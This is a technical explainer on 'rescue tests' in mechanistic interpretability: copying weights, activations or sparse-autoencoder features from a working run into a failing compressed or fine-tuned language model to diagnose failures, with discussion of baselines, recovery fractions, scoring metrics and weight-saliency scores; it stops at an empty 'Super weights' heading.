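# Rescue tests with salient weights and sparse features: diagnosing why a language model fails on specific inputs

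## What a rescue test is and which parts of a model it changes

A rescue test is a way to find out why a language model gets a particular input wrong. The experimenter copies a small set of internal values from a successful run into a comparable failed run and checks whether the model now gives the right answer. If it does, those values were enough to undo the failure. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers have mostly copied values between two runs of the same unmodified model, with the prompt changed or garbled in one of them. When the failing model is a compressed or fine-tuned version of another, the values can come from the original instead, but this work is newer and less developed.

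Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, ran tests of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. They gave it factual sentences to finish, built from templates such as "The capital of [X] is". At its normal 16 bits per weight, the model got 7,777 of them right. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight got 2,116 of those 7,777 wrong. The items that the intact model gets right and the damaged one gets wrong are called the failing set. The researchers then made another 4-bit copy but kept the first two of its 32 layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. This copy answered 67.91% of the failing set correctly, or about 1,437 facts. The two layers were only partly restored, since 8 bits is half of what the original has.

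In a different experiment, they left the compressed weights unchanged. They ran the intact model on the same prompt, recorded the vector it computed at the last token of the subject's name, and pasted that vector into the 4-bit copy at the same place. Doing this in the early layers markedly raised the probability of the right answer. The run that supplies the good values, here the intact model's, is called the reference run.

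### The parts of a model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In their survey of the field, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer $l$ in two steps, leaving out normalisation:

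$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attn}^{l}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{mlp}^{l}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Attention is the step that moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much to take from every earlier token and adds the resulting mixture to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. In Llama and many other recent models it has a gate:

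$$\text{mlp}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that lets positive numbers through and shrinks most negative ones to near zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate therefore controls how much of each entry of $W_{\text{up}}x$ reaches the output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$. A rounding error large enough to flip the sign of a gate input can switch an entry on or off. In a 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues found these sign flips in more than 30% of cases.

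The matrices $W$ hold weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes with these weights on a given prompt, such as the residual stream, a head's output or a gate value, and they last only for that run.

Quantisation stores these numbers with fewer bits. In its simplest form, round-to-nearest, it lays evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest value in a block of weights and moves each weight to the nearest level. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, give the distance between levels, for $N$ bits, as

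$$\Delta = \frac{\max - \min}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.07 and 0.07. With $N=4$ there are seven steps of 0.02, and rounding moves no weight by more than 0.01. If the same block also contains a single weight of 1.33, the step grows to 0.2, so every other weight rounds to either −0.07 or 0.13 and most of the detail in those weights is lost. Practical methods are more sophisticated (GPTQ, which Zhou and colleagues used, chooses the rounded values to keep each layer's output close to the original), but outliers cause the same problem.

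Pruning removes weights from a model, usually by setting them to zero. Most weights can be removed with little effect, but removing certain ones does serious damage. When Yu and colleagues set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. Removing 7,000 of the other largest weights lowered accuracy by less than one point. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%; without that one weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues call this kind of weight a super weight. A salient weight is a looser and more useful notion. It is a weight whose change would, by some estimate, affect the output far more than changing a typical weight would. Size alone is a poor guide to which weights matter. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin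 and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights at coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they chose the weights by magnitude, and removing them had no measurable effect.

### Sparse features

Activation vectors are hard to interpret, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a short list of active items from a large dictionary. It has an encoder, which produces the sparse code $a$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from it:

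$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the dictionary misses. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes activity in the code, which pushes most entries of $a$ to zero. Writing $v_i$ for the direction that the decoder assigns to entry $i$, the original vector comes apart exactly as

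$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$$

A sparse feature is one entry of the dictionary, with a direction $v_i$ and a strength $a_i$ on a given token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing a person could name, but this isn't guaranteed, because the training objective has no term for meaning. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports features in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, that respond to whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Human raters also judged features in general to be easier to interpret than single neurons.

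Their dictionaries had 64 times as many entries as the vectors they described, and the error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues keep $\varepsilon$ in the calculation as a component in its own right, and this matters for a rescue test. To restore feature $i$ in a failing run, one adds only the difference in that feature:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{fail}} + (a_i^{\text{ref}} - a_i^{\text{fail}})\,v_i$$

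The other features and the error $\varepsilon$ keep their values from the failing input. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ would also delete $\varepsilon$, and the model's performance got much worse when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream.

### Rescue and ablation

Ablation, the older and more familiar experiment, starts from a run that works, removes or damages one part, and checks whether the answer breaks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the two directions "denoising" (putting good values into a bad run) and "noising" (putting bad values into a good run). A successful rescue shows that restoring the part was sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while a damaging ablation shows that the part was necessary to keep it, and neither result implies the other.

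Take two parts, A and B, that both feed a third part which produces the answer. In the failing run both are corrupted.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Restore A alone in the failing run | Corrupt A alone in the working run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | The answer stays wrong | The answer breaks |
| Either one will do | The answer comes back | The answer survives |

In the first row, someone who restores parts one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, while ablation finds both. In the second row, ablating one part at a time misses both and restoration finds them, because either part is enough on its own.

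Zhou and colleagues found something like the first row. When they quantised only the attention weights to 4 bits, the model got 53.88% of the failing set right; when they quantised only the MLP weights, it got 38.04% right. Quantising attention alone therefore made the model fail on about 46% of the facts, and quantising the MLPs alone made it fail on about 62%. Those shares total 108%, so at least 8% of the facts failed in both cases. Assuming the rounding was the same in each copy of the model, restoring just the attention weights or just the MLP weights could not have rescued those facts.

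Because later layers build on earlier ones, a successful rescue of an activation shows that the rest of the run can finish correctly from that point, but the original damage may lie anywhere before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron brings back the answer, because the neuron's clean value already contains the head's work. Restoring only the head does not, since "Peace" is still corrupted. Ablation would identify the head, the neuron and both words.

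### Where the method came from

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) described this design in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and called it causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three times on each factual prompt. In the first, clean run, the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the same noise but restored the model's internal state at one token and one layer to its value from the clean run, then let the computation continue.

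Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points, a little under half of the gap. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs by only 1.6. This difference was the basis for locating the recall of facts in the middle MLP layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the procedure on Google's Gemma-2-2B and, based on the result, edits facts in layers 3 to 10. The procedure's weakness is that the failure is artificial. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise the model can recover the fact without any restoration, so the findings depend on how much noise the experimenter adds.

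Later work took the good values from a second model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then ask about one of them ("Box F contains the"). Llama-7B got 66% right, and two versions of it with further training on arithmetic got 82%. The experiment ran the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying only the heads that fetch the object's name once its position is known was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned level. Patching between models always requires them to encode information in compatible ways. Fine-tuning could have changed the heads' encoding and made their outputs useless to the base model.

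Engineers working on compression had meanwhile developed something similar for practical reasons. *LLM.int8()* (2022) describes a scheme that finds the few activation dimensions with very large values, about 0.1% of the total, and multiplies them in 16 bits, while more than 99.9% of values stay in 8. SpQR, a 2023 method, similarly keeps sensitive weights at high precision, and Zhou and colleagues compare their own repair to it. These methods showed that protecting a small fraction of a model's values can preserve its performance when the rest are compressed. But they protect those values in advance and for every input, so they don't diagnose individual failures.

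### Weights, activations and features as things to restore

Restoring weights changes the model itself, so it affects every token of every prompt. If the correct answer returns, the damage stored in those weights explains the failure, or enough of it to change the result. Those weights may still not be the right ones to retrain. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, a small open model, accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from about 61% to 25%, which is chance. Restoring one critical weight also may not restore what its layer computes. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) concluded from compression experiments on Llama-2-7B that recovering the super weight was necessary but not sufficient for recovering the activations, partly because a layer with no super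 weight was just as sensitive to compression.

An activation belongs to one prompt, one layer and usually one token. Restoring it helps only if the failing run has lost information by that point and the later layers, which are still damaged, can use that information. Zhou and colleagues' 2-bit model did not meet the second condition. Pasting in the clean vector at the subject's name did nothing because the later layers could no longer process it.

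Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of restoration. The super weight in Llama-7B produces one enormous activation that persists through the later layers. When they deleted the weight and manually restored this activation, average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, recovering 42% of the accuracy lost to the deletion. The weight must therefore also affect accuracy in other ways. The 42% is only a rough summary because recovery varied widely across the seven benchmarks. Two returned to their original scores to two decimal places, while LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, reached 12.79%, compared with 73.51% originally.

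A sparse feature is a piece of an activation, and restoring it can help identify what information went missing, as well as where. If restoring one feature for a plural subject brings back the right verb, the experimenter has a candidate explanation in words, which neither a matrix coordinate nor a whole residual vector provides. A negative result is harder to use because the missing information may be in the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ or spread over many features that have little effect individually.

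## Choosing the failing inputs, the reference run and the score

A rescue test starts from individual failures, which are hard to find from an average score. The usual average for compressed language models is perplexity. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Common words dominate the result because they make up most of any text.

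Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to define every word in one sentence and, separately, to write sentences containing it. They repeated both tests at several levels of compression, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The 2.6-bit copy replied that the word might be a misspelling of "dire", but still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Over the whole list, this copy lost 43.6% of the model's correct definitions, while its success rate at including the word in a sentence fell by only 2.1%.

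Its perplexity rose by 47.6%. Perplexity rose by almost as much, 44.7%, in a 2.6-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only 3.6% of its definitions. One copy of Llama-3.2-1B also lost 43.6%, and its perplexity rose by 93.7%. Across nine sets of copies, larger rises in perplexity went with larger losses (rank correlation 0.96), so perplexity is a reasonable indicator of overall damage. But it doesn't show which words to investigate, or even that definitions are the problem.

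Comparing the two copies item by item shows which inputs the compressed copy fails on. Granite defined 362 words correctly at 16 bits and 204 at 2.6 bits, a net loss of 158. It lost 179 words and gained 21, and the 179 are the failing set. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) reports a more extreme form of the same cancellation in image classifiers. An 8-bit copy of ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of the original's decisions, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because it introduced 114 errors and fixed 102.

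The scoring rule also affects which inputs count as failures. Singh and colleagues accepted a definition if it contained one of about seven listed synonyms or phrases. They then had a second language model judge every definition, and it agreed with a human on 62 of 65. For their models under two billion weights, the judge rated 25.6% of the definitions rejected at the strongest compression as correct but worded differently. A restoration that only changed the wording could therefore be counted as a rescue. They did remove one source of noise by having the model always choose its most likely next token (greedy decoding), since a failure in one random sample may disappear in the next.

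### Borderline inputs

Picking inputs because the model fails on them creates a selection bias. Accuracy on these inputs starts at 0%, so any change to the model can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a model fails on 1,000 inputs, narrowly preferring a wrong answer to the right one each time, and any small perturbation, even a random one, corrects 30% of these failures. An experimenter restores some carefully chosen weights, and the model now gets 400 of the inputs right. Almost any change would have corrected about 300, so the effect specific to those weights is 10 percentage points, not 40. The experimenter has to measure the 30% with a matched control, which perturbs the same inputs by a matched amount.

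Failing sets from compressed models are likely to contain many such inputs. Rane measured each input's margin, the difference between the probabilities of the original model's top two answers. In DeiT, a small image classifier, 84% of the decisions changed by one 8-bit recipe were on the 10% of inputs with the smallest margins. For language models, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that wrong answers have smaller margins than right ones and change at least twice as often under compression.

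The invented numbers are close to some real ones. In an exploratory analysis of four image classifiers, Rane kept one type of operation at a time at full precision and counted how many of the decisions that had changed in the 8-bit copy returned to the original. For DeiT, the best choice repaired 55%. Rane then built a second 8-bit copy with the same recipe, changing only the random sample of 256 inputs used to set the rounding scales. This copy kept no operations at full precision, yet it agreed with the original on 46% of the same inputs, so only about 9 points of the repair were specific to the restored operation type. For EfficientNet, whose 8-bit copy had lost much of its accuracy, the figures were 49% and 10%, so about 39 points were specific.

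The baseline can also be zero. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes 27 failures that appeared when researchers reworded a prompt. Restoring the attention output from the original wording rescued 13 of them, while 108 random edits of matched size rescued none. The test is small, but it shows why the baseline needs to be measured each time.

The failing set needs a comparison set of inputs that both runs get right, preferably with similar margins. Easy inputs would stay correct under almost any intervention and make it look safer than it is. In Rane's test, keeping EfficientNet's Sigmoid operations at full precision and the rest at 8 bits changed about half of the decisions that compression had left unchanged. Rescue rates are also hard to compare between models when each model is tested on different prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) tests each model on 50 prompts that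 model had failed, so a higher rescue rate in one model may only mean that its failures were easier to reverse.

### Where the restored values come from

The reference run determines which differences a restoration can reveal.

| Reference run | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact copy of the same model | Prompt, architecture, original training | Whatever compression or damage changed |
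| Related fine-tuned model | Prompt and architecture | Weights, through further training |
| Paired prompt | All weights | Part of the prompt |
| Good completion of the same prompt | All weights and the prompt | The tokens generated so far |

For a compression failure, the original uncompressed model is the natural choice for the reference run. The two runs differ only because of the compression, and early on they still represent information in much the same way. This reference doesn't help when the original model fails too.

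A fine-tuned model can supply an ability that the base model lacks, but fine-tuning may have changed many things at once. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers first took one plane of a fine-tuned model's activations that they had reason to think mattered and copied it into the base model. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. When they instead copied the 16 main directions in which the two models' activations differed, the base model reached about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, which showed that the improvement could be transferred but lay outside the plane.

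How much of the improvement can be transferred also depends on the behaviour. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gave a base model the stored attention values that its fine-tuned version had computed from the prompt. This alone brought out conventions and dispositions learned in fine-tuning, but most of the capabilities tested also needed the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that copying a component's activation can transfer an ability even if the component's own weights don't implement it.

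Paired prompts avoid differences in weights, but the pair has to be well made. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. They used prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct completion is "Mary". One method replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which gives another ordinary sentence whose correct completion is "John". The other added random noise to that token's vector, as in causal tracing.

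GPT-2 small has heads that copy the name they attend to. On the intact prompt, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other, which suggests the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally direct the name-copying heads. This brought back the whole preference for the right answer when the name had been swapped, but only about half of it when noise had been added. They therefore recommended swaps wherever a suitable token exists.

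A good completion of the same prompt is the reference run that starts out most like the failing run. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) samples a prompt repeatedly, takes a correct run and a hallucinated one, and copies the residual stream from the correct run into the hallucinated one at the same layer and generation step. It also measures how often resampling the prompt without a patch gives a correct answer, since a rescue rate means little without that baseline.

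Once the two completions diverge, though, the words at the same step may be unrelated. The completions may also differ in length, in which case *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers in training, cuts the source to the target's length and copies position by position. Good completions can also differ from bad ones in ways that have little to do with reasoning. In one set of Llama-3.1-8B outputs described in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), 99% of the good completions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Values copied from a good run might therefore encode little besides whether the run finished.

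### A paired-prompt study of backfiring instructions

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) used paired prompts to study why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, produces a word it has just been told to avoid. Rana collected 2,500 prompts, each with one expected word, such as "The capital of France is ___", and ran each in two forms. Both forms asked for exactly one English word, and the second also told the model not to use the expected word.

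Rana writes $P_0$ for the probability of the expected word without the instruction and $P_1$ for the probability with it. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's greedy answer contained the forbidden word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. In random samples, the model broke the rule 5% of the time when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was at least 0.8.

Failures therefore had a much higher average $P_0$ than successes (0.80 against 0.39), so Rana compared the two groups within bands of $P_0$. In the highest band, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.90 in successes but by only 0.19 in failures. In the lowest band, it raised the probability by 0.41 in failures. Rana acknowledges that part of this contrast is circular, because a prompt counts as a failure only if $P_1$ is high.

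The patching experiment used 250 of these prompts. Rana ran each prompt with the instruction and replaced the residual stream at the position where the answer begins, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the instruction. Patching layers 0–17 had almost no effect. Patching later layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. Rana concludes that layers 20–27 carry the instruction's effect, which suppresses the word in successes and promotes it in failures.

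The largest of these numbers, 0.38 at layer 27, does not help locate the failure. Replacing the state after the last layer reproduces the other run's output, so 0.38 is just the average of $P_0 - P_1$ for those prompts. The earlier layers are more useful. Between layers 20 and 25, the patch lowered the probability by 0.05 to 0.15 in failures and raised it by at most 0.07 in successes.

The result for failures also depends on which failures Rana chose to patch. About 70% of all failures were in the highest band of $P_0$, but Rana sampled equally from five bands, so the highest band supplied only a fifth of the patched failures. In that band, the instruction still lowers the forbidden word's probability, and undoing its effect completely would raise that probability on average. If the sample had kept the failures' natural proportions, the average drop after patching would probably be smaller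 and might become a rise.

A more basic problem is that the reference run lacks the behaviour a rescue test tries to restore. It leaves out the instruction to avoid the word, so the model usually produces the word when $P_0$ is high. Comparing the two runs can show what the instruction changed, but a rescue would need a reference run in which the model avoids the word, perhaps the same question with the instruction rephrased.

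In the study's first version, the patching code mistakenly reused a stored state that earlier patches had altered. Rana reran everything and added a check that a run with nothing patched reproduces the original output exactly.

### The recovery fraction

Let $m$ be a score for the answer, with higher values better. The recovery fraction is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{failing}}}{m_{\text{reference}} - m_{\text{failing}}}$$

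The score $R$ is 0 if the restoration changes nothing and 1 if it closes the whole gap. For the single state that Meng and colleagues restored in GPT-2 XL, $R$ was 8.7/18.6, or 0.47.

$R$ can fall below 0 or above 1 because some parts of the model lower the score even in a good run. Suppose the failing run scores −1 and the reference run scores +1, a gap of 2. Restoring part A alone adds 3 and brings the score to 2, so $R = 3/2 = 1.5$. Restoring part B alone subtracts 1 and brings the score to −2, so $R = -1/2 = -0.5$. Restoring both brings the score to +1, so $R = 1$.

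*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) is stricter and treats any value above 1 as illegitimate and, in one of its models, as evidence of an invalid patch. This is too strict when only a single part is patched, as the example shows. But when the residual stream is replaced at every token position in a model with unchanged weights, the rest of the computation has to match the reference run, so any value other than 1 means there is a bug. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read charts, leaves $R$ unclipped, which keeps values above 1 visible.

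A small gap makes $R$ unstable. Suppose a restoration gains 5 units on an input with a gap of 10, and 0.3 on an input with a gap of 0.1. The two fractions are 0.5 and 3, and their mean is 1.75. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives a more sensible 0.52. For the same reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports raw score differences where the runs being compared are nearly identical.

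Averages can mislead even when no gaps are tiny. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measured the accuracy that patching recovered across many tasks and layers. The mean was 0.275 and the median 0.067 for Llama-3.1, compared with 0.207 and 0 for Gemma-2. A few strong recoveries accounted for most of the average.

### Choosing the score

$R$ also depends on what $m$ measures. On a single input, the probability of the right token and its logarithm always rank restorations in the same order, because the logarithm only ever increases with the probability. They can disagree once one averages over several inputs. Here is an invented example with two failing inputs, where some wrong answer has a probability of 0.50 on the first and remains well ahead on the second:

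| | Restore part A | Restore part B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer's probability, input 1 | 0.40 → 0.60 | stays at 0.40 |
| Right answer's probability, input 2 | stays at 0.001 | 0.001 → 0.05 |
| Mean gain in probability | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Mean gain in log-probability | 0.20 | 1.96 |
| Answers rescued | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A scores higher on probability and accuracy, but B scores much higher on log-probability. B might supply half of what input 2 needs, which accuracy wouldn't show. But its score might also reflect a large relative change in a probability too small to matter. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating a patch that changes the log-probability but not the top answer as having affected the model without transferring the computation.

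Zhang and Nanda found that probability can also miss heads that hurt the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely. With the name swapped, the right name's probability averaged only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if the drop was at least about 0.027, and they missed one of the two because its drop was 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they could detect neither head.

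They recommended the logit difference instead. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities, and the metric subtracts the wrong answer's logit from the right one's. The difference has no lower limit, so it can reflect the full effect of a harmful part. It also doesn't change when a head raises every name's logit equally, which would raise the right name's probability without helping the model choose between the names. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several metrics and also chose a logit difference, partly because the probability scores fell within a narrow range.

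The logit difference can also mislead because it compares only two chosen answers, and it can favour the right one even when a third token scores higher than both. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore also reports the difference in probability, which stays near zero when both answers are unlikely. A rescue test should be judged by how many right answers return under the rule that defined the failures. The logit difference is more useful for ranking parts and finding partial effects. If the answer has several tokens, the score should cover all of them. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* does this by adding up their log-probabilities. Otherwise, a restoration could get credit for a wrong number whose first digit is right.

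## Ranking weights: which few to restore

A language model has billions of weights, so an experimenter can't restore them one at a time and rerun the failing inputs after each. Grouping the weights into blocks doesn't help much. *ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) divided Gemma2-9B into blocks of 64 by 64 weights and still had about 2.2 million blocks to choose from. A rescue test therefore needs a score that takes little compute and estimates the effect of every weight at once, so that the experimenter can restore only the top few. Most of these scores come from compression research, where engineers use them to decide which weights to protect.

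### One expansion, several scores

Let $w$ be the original weights, $\tilde w$ the weights of the failing copy, and $\delta = \tilde w - w$ the difference. Let $L$ be the loss, for example the negative log-probability of the right answer, so that lower is better. For small changes,

$$L(\tilde w) - L(w) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as weight $i$ increases. The curvature $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which $g_i$ changes as weight $j$ increases. When $i$ and $j$ differ, $H_{ij}$ describes how errors in the two weights reinforce or cancel each other. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to update the weights, gives every $g_i$. But a model with a billion weights has a billion squared curvature entries, far too many to compute, so every practical score omits at least some of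 them.

Ranking weights by size ignores more information than the other methods do. If the gradient is zero, all weights have the same curvature, and no weights interact, then deleting a weight ($\delta_i = -w_i$) raises the loss in proportion to $w_i^2$, so the largest weights matter most. Hassibi and Stork pointed out in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that ranking by size depends on these conditions, and they found strong interactions in every problem they tried. Size is also a poor guide in a quantised model, because rounding moves a weight to a nearby level, and the distance it moves has little to do with its size.

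Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, had already replaced size with $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$, which accounts for the curvature of the loss along each weight. They ignored interactions between weights and assumed the gradient was zero because training had finished. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 weights, their predictions matched the actual loss until they had deleted about 800 weights. Hassibi and Stork then added the interactions. Their score, $w_i^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$, is the predicted increase in loss after the other weights are adjusted to compensate for the deleted one as fully as possible.

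Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, adapted this to rounding. They score the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\delta_{ij}^2}{2\,[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

Here $X$ contains the layer's inputs on calibration text, a small sample of ordinary writing. A weight scores high if rounding changed it a lot, its inputs are large, and the other inputs are too different for their weights to compensate. In some cases 1% of the weights accounted for over 75% of the rounding error, and SpQR keeps about 1% of weights in 16 bits. But the formula measures error only in the layer's own output, so it scores an error that later layers magnify no higher than an equally large one that has no effect on the answer. GPTQ, the quantisation method behind several of the results above, has the same limitation. *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization*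 (2026) describes GPTQ as replacing the output side of the curvature with an identity matrix.

Error compensation can also mislead a rescue test. GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset each error. Suppose it rounds weight A up and lowers weight B to compensate. Restoring only A leaves B too low, which may make the output worse.

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method for running models on small devices, uses a much simpler score. It ranks the columns of a matrix, called input channels, by the average size of the activation that each one multiplies. The score doesn't depend on how much rounding changed the weights.

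Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, start from the gradient term and estimate the damage from rounding one weight as $|g_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}|$. They took the idea from attribution patching, which estimates the effect of activation patching by multiplying the difference between two activations by a gradient. For a layer that computes $y = Wx$, Li and colleagues show that on a single token this splits into three factors:

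$$|g_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}| = |g^{(y)}_i|\cdot|x_j|\cdot|\delta_{ij}|$$

The first factor is how strongly output $i$ affects the loss, the second is the size of the input, and the third is the size of the rounding error. AWQ uses only the second. SpQR uses the second and third and adjusts for correlated inputs. The gradient score uses all three but leaves out curvature. *SFMP* (2026) uses another common score, which averages $g_i^2\,\delta_i^2$ over calibration text as a stand-in for the curvature term. On a single input, this is the square of the gradient score, so it ranks the weights in the same order.

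Xiao and colleagues also multiply their score by $|w_{ij}|$, because a weight that happens to lie close to a rounding level gets a score near zero, however important it is to the model. This is sensible when designing a compressed model, since the levels may still shift. In a rescue test the levels are final, and a score near zero is correct because restoring a weight that rounding barely changed can't recover a lost answer.

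### An example with four weights

Suppose one output is $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$, and the model answers correctly if $y$ is above 0.7. Rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.2.

| Weight | Original | Rounded | Input on the failing prompt | Change in $y$ from restoring it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.015 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.2 | 8 | +0.08 |
| C | −0.31 | −0.4 | 3 | +0.27 |
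| D | 0.48 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.08 |

The original weights give $y = 0.755$, a correct answer, and the rounded ones give 0.5. Ranking by magnitude selects A, and ranking by activation selects B. Restoring either one fails, and restoring both raises $y$ to only 0.565. The gradient score selects C, which has neither the largest weight nor the largest input, and restoring C raises $y$ to 0.77.

The published methods take absolute values, which gives B and D the same score, even though restoring B helps and restoring D makes the failure worse. For a rescue test, it is better to keep the sign and rank weights by $g_i\delta_i$, the predicted fall in the loss from restoring each one.

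### AWQ's original test

Lin and colleagues tested their choice of channels on models from the older OPT family. They rounded the models to 3 bits, kept a small share of the channels in 16 bits, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They compared choosing the channels by the size of their activations, by the size of their weights, and at random.

| Model | 16-bit original | All 3-bit | 1% kept, by activation | 1% kept, by weight size | 1% kept, at random |
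|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

Choosing channels by activation closed 96–99% of the perplexity gap, and keeping even 0.1% of channels this way closed at least 90%. Choosing by weight size did little better than chance. On OPT-13B it raised perplexity to 48.96 with 1% of channels kept and to 54.49 with 3%, possibly because some of the rounding errors had been cancelling each other.

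This is strong evidence against ranking by magnitude, and the random choice makes the comparison fair. It is weaker evidence about individual failures, because the measure was average perplexity. The method Lin and colleagues released scales up the important channels before rounding to reduce their relative error, rather than keeping any in 16 bits.

### Super weights

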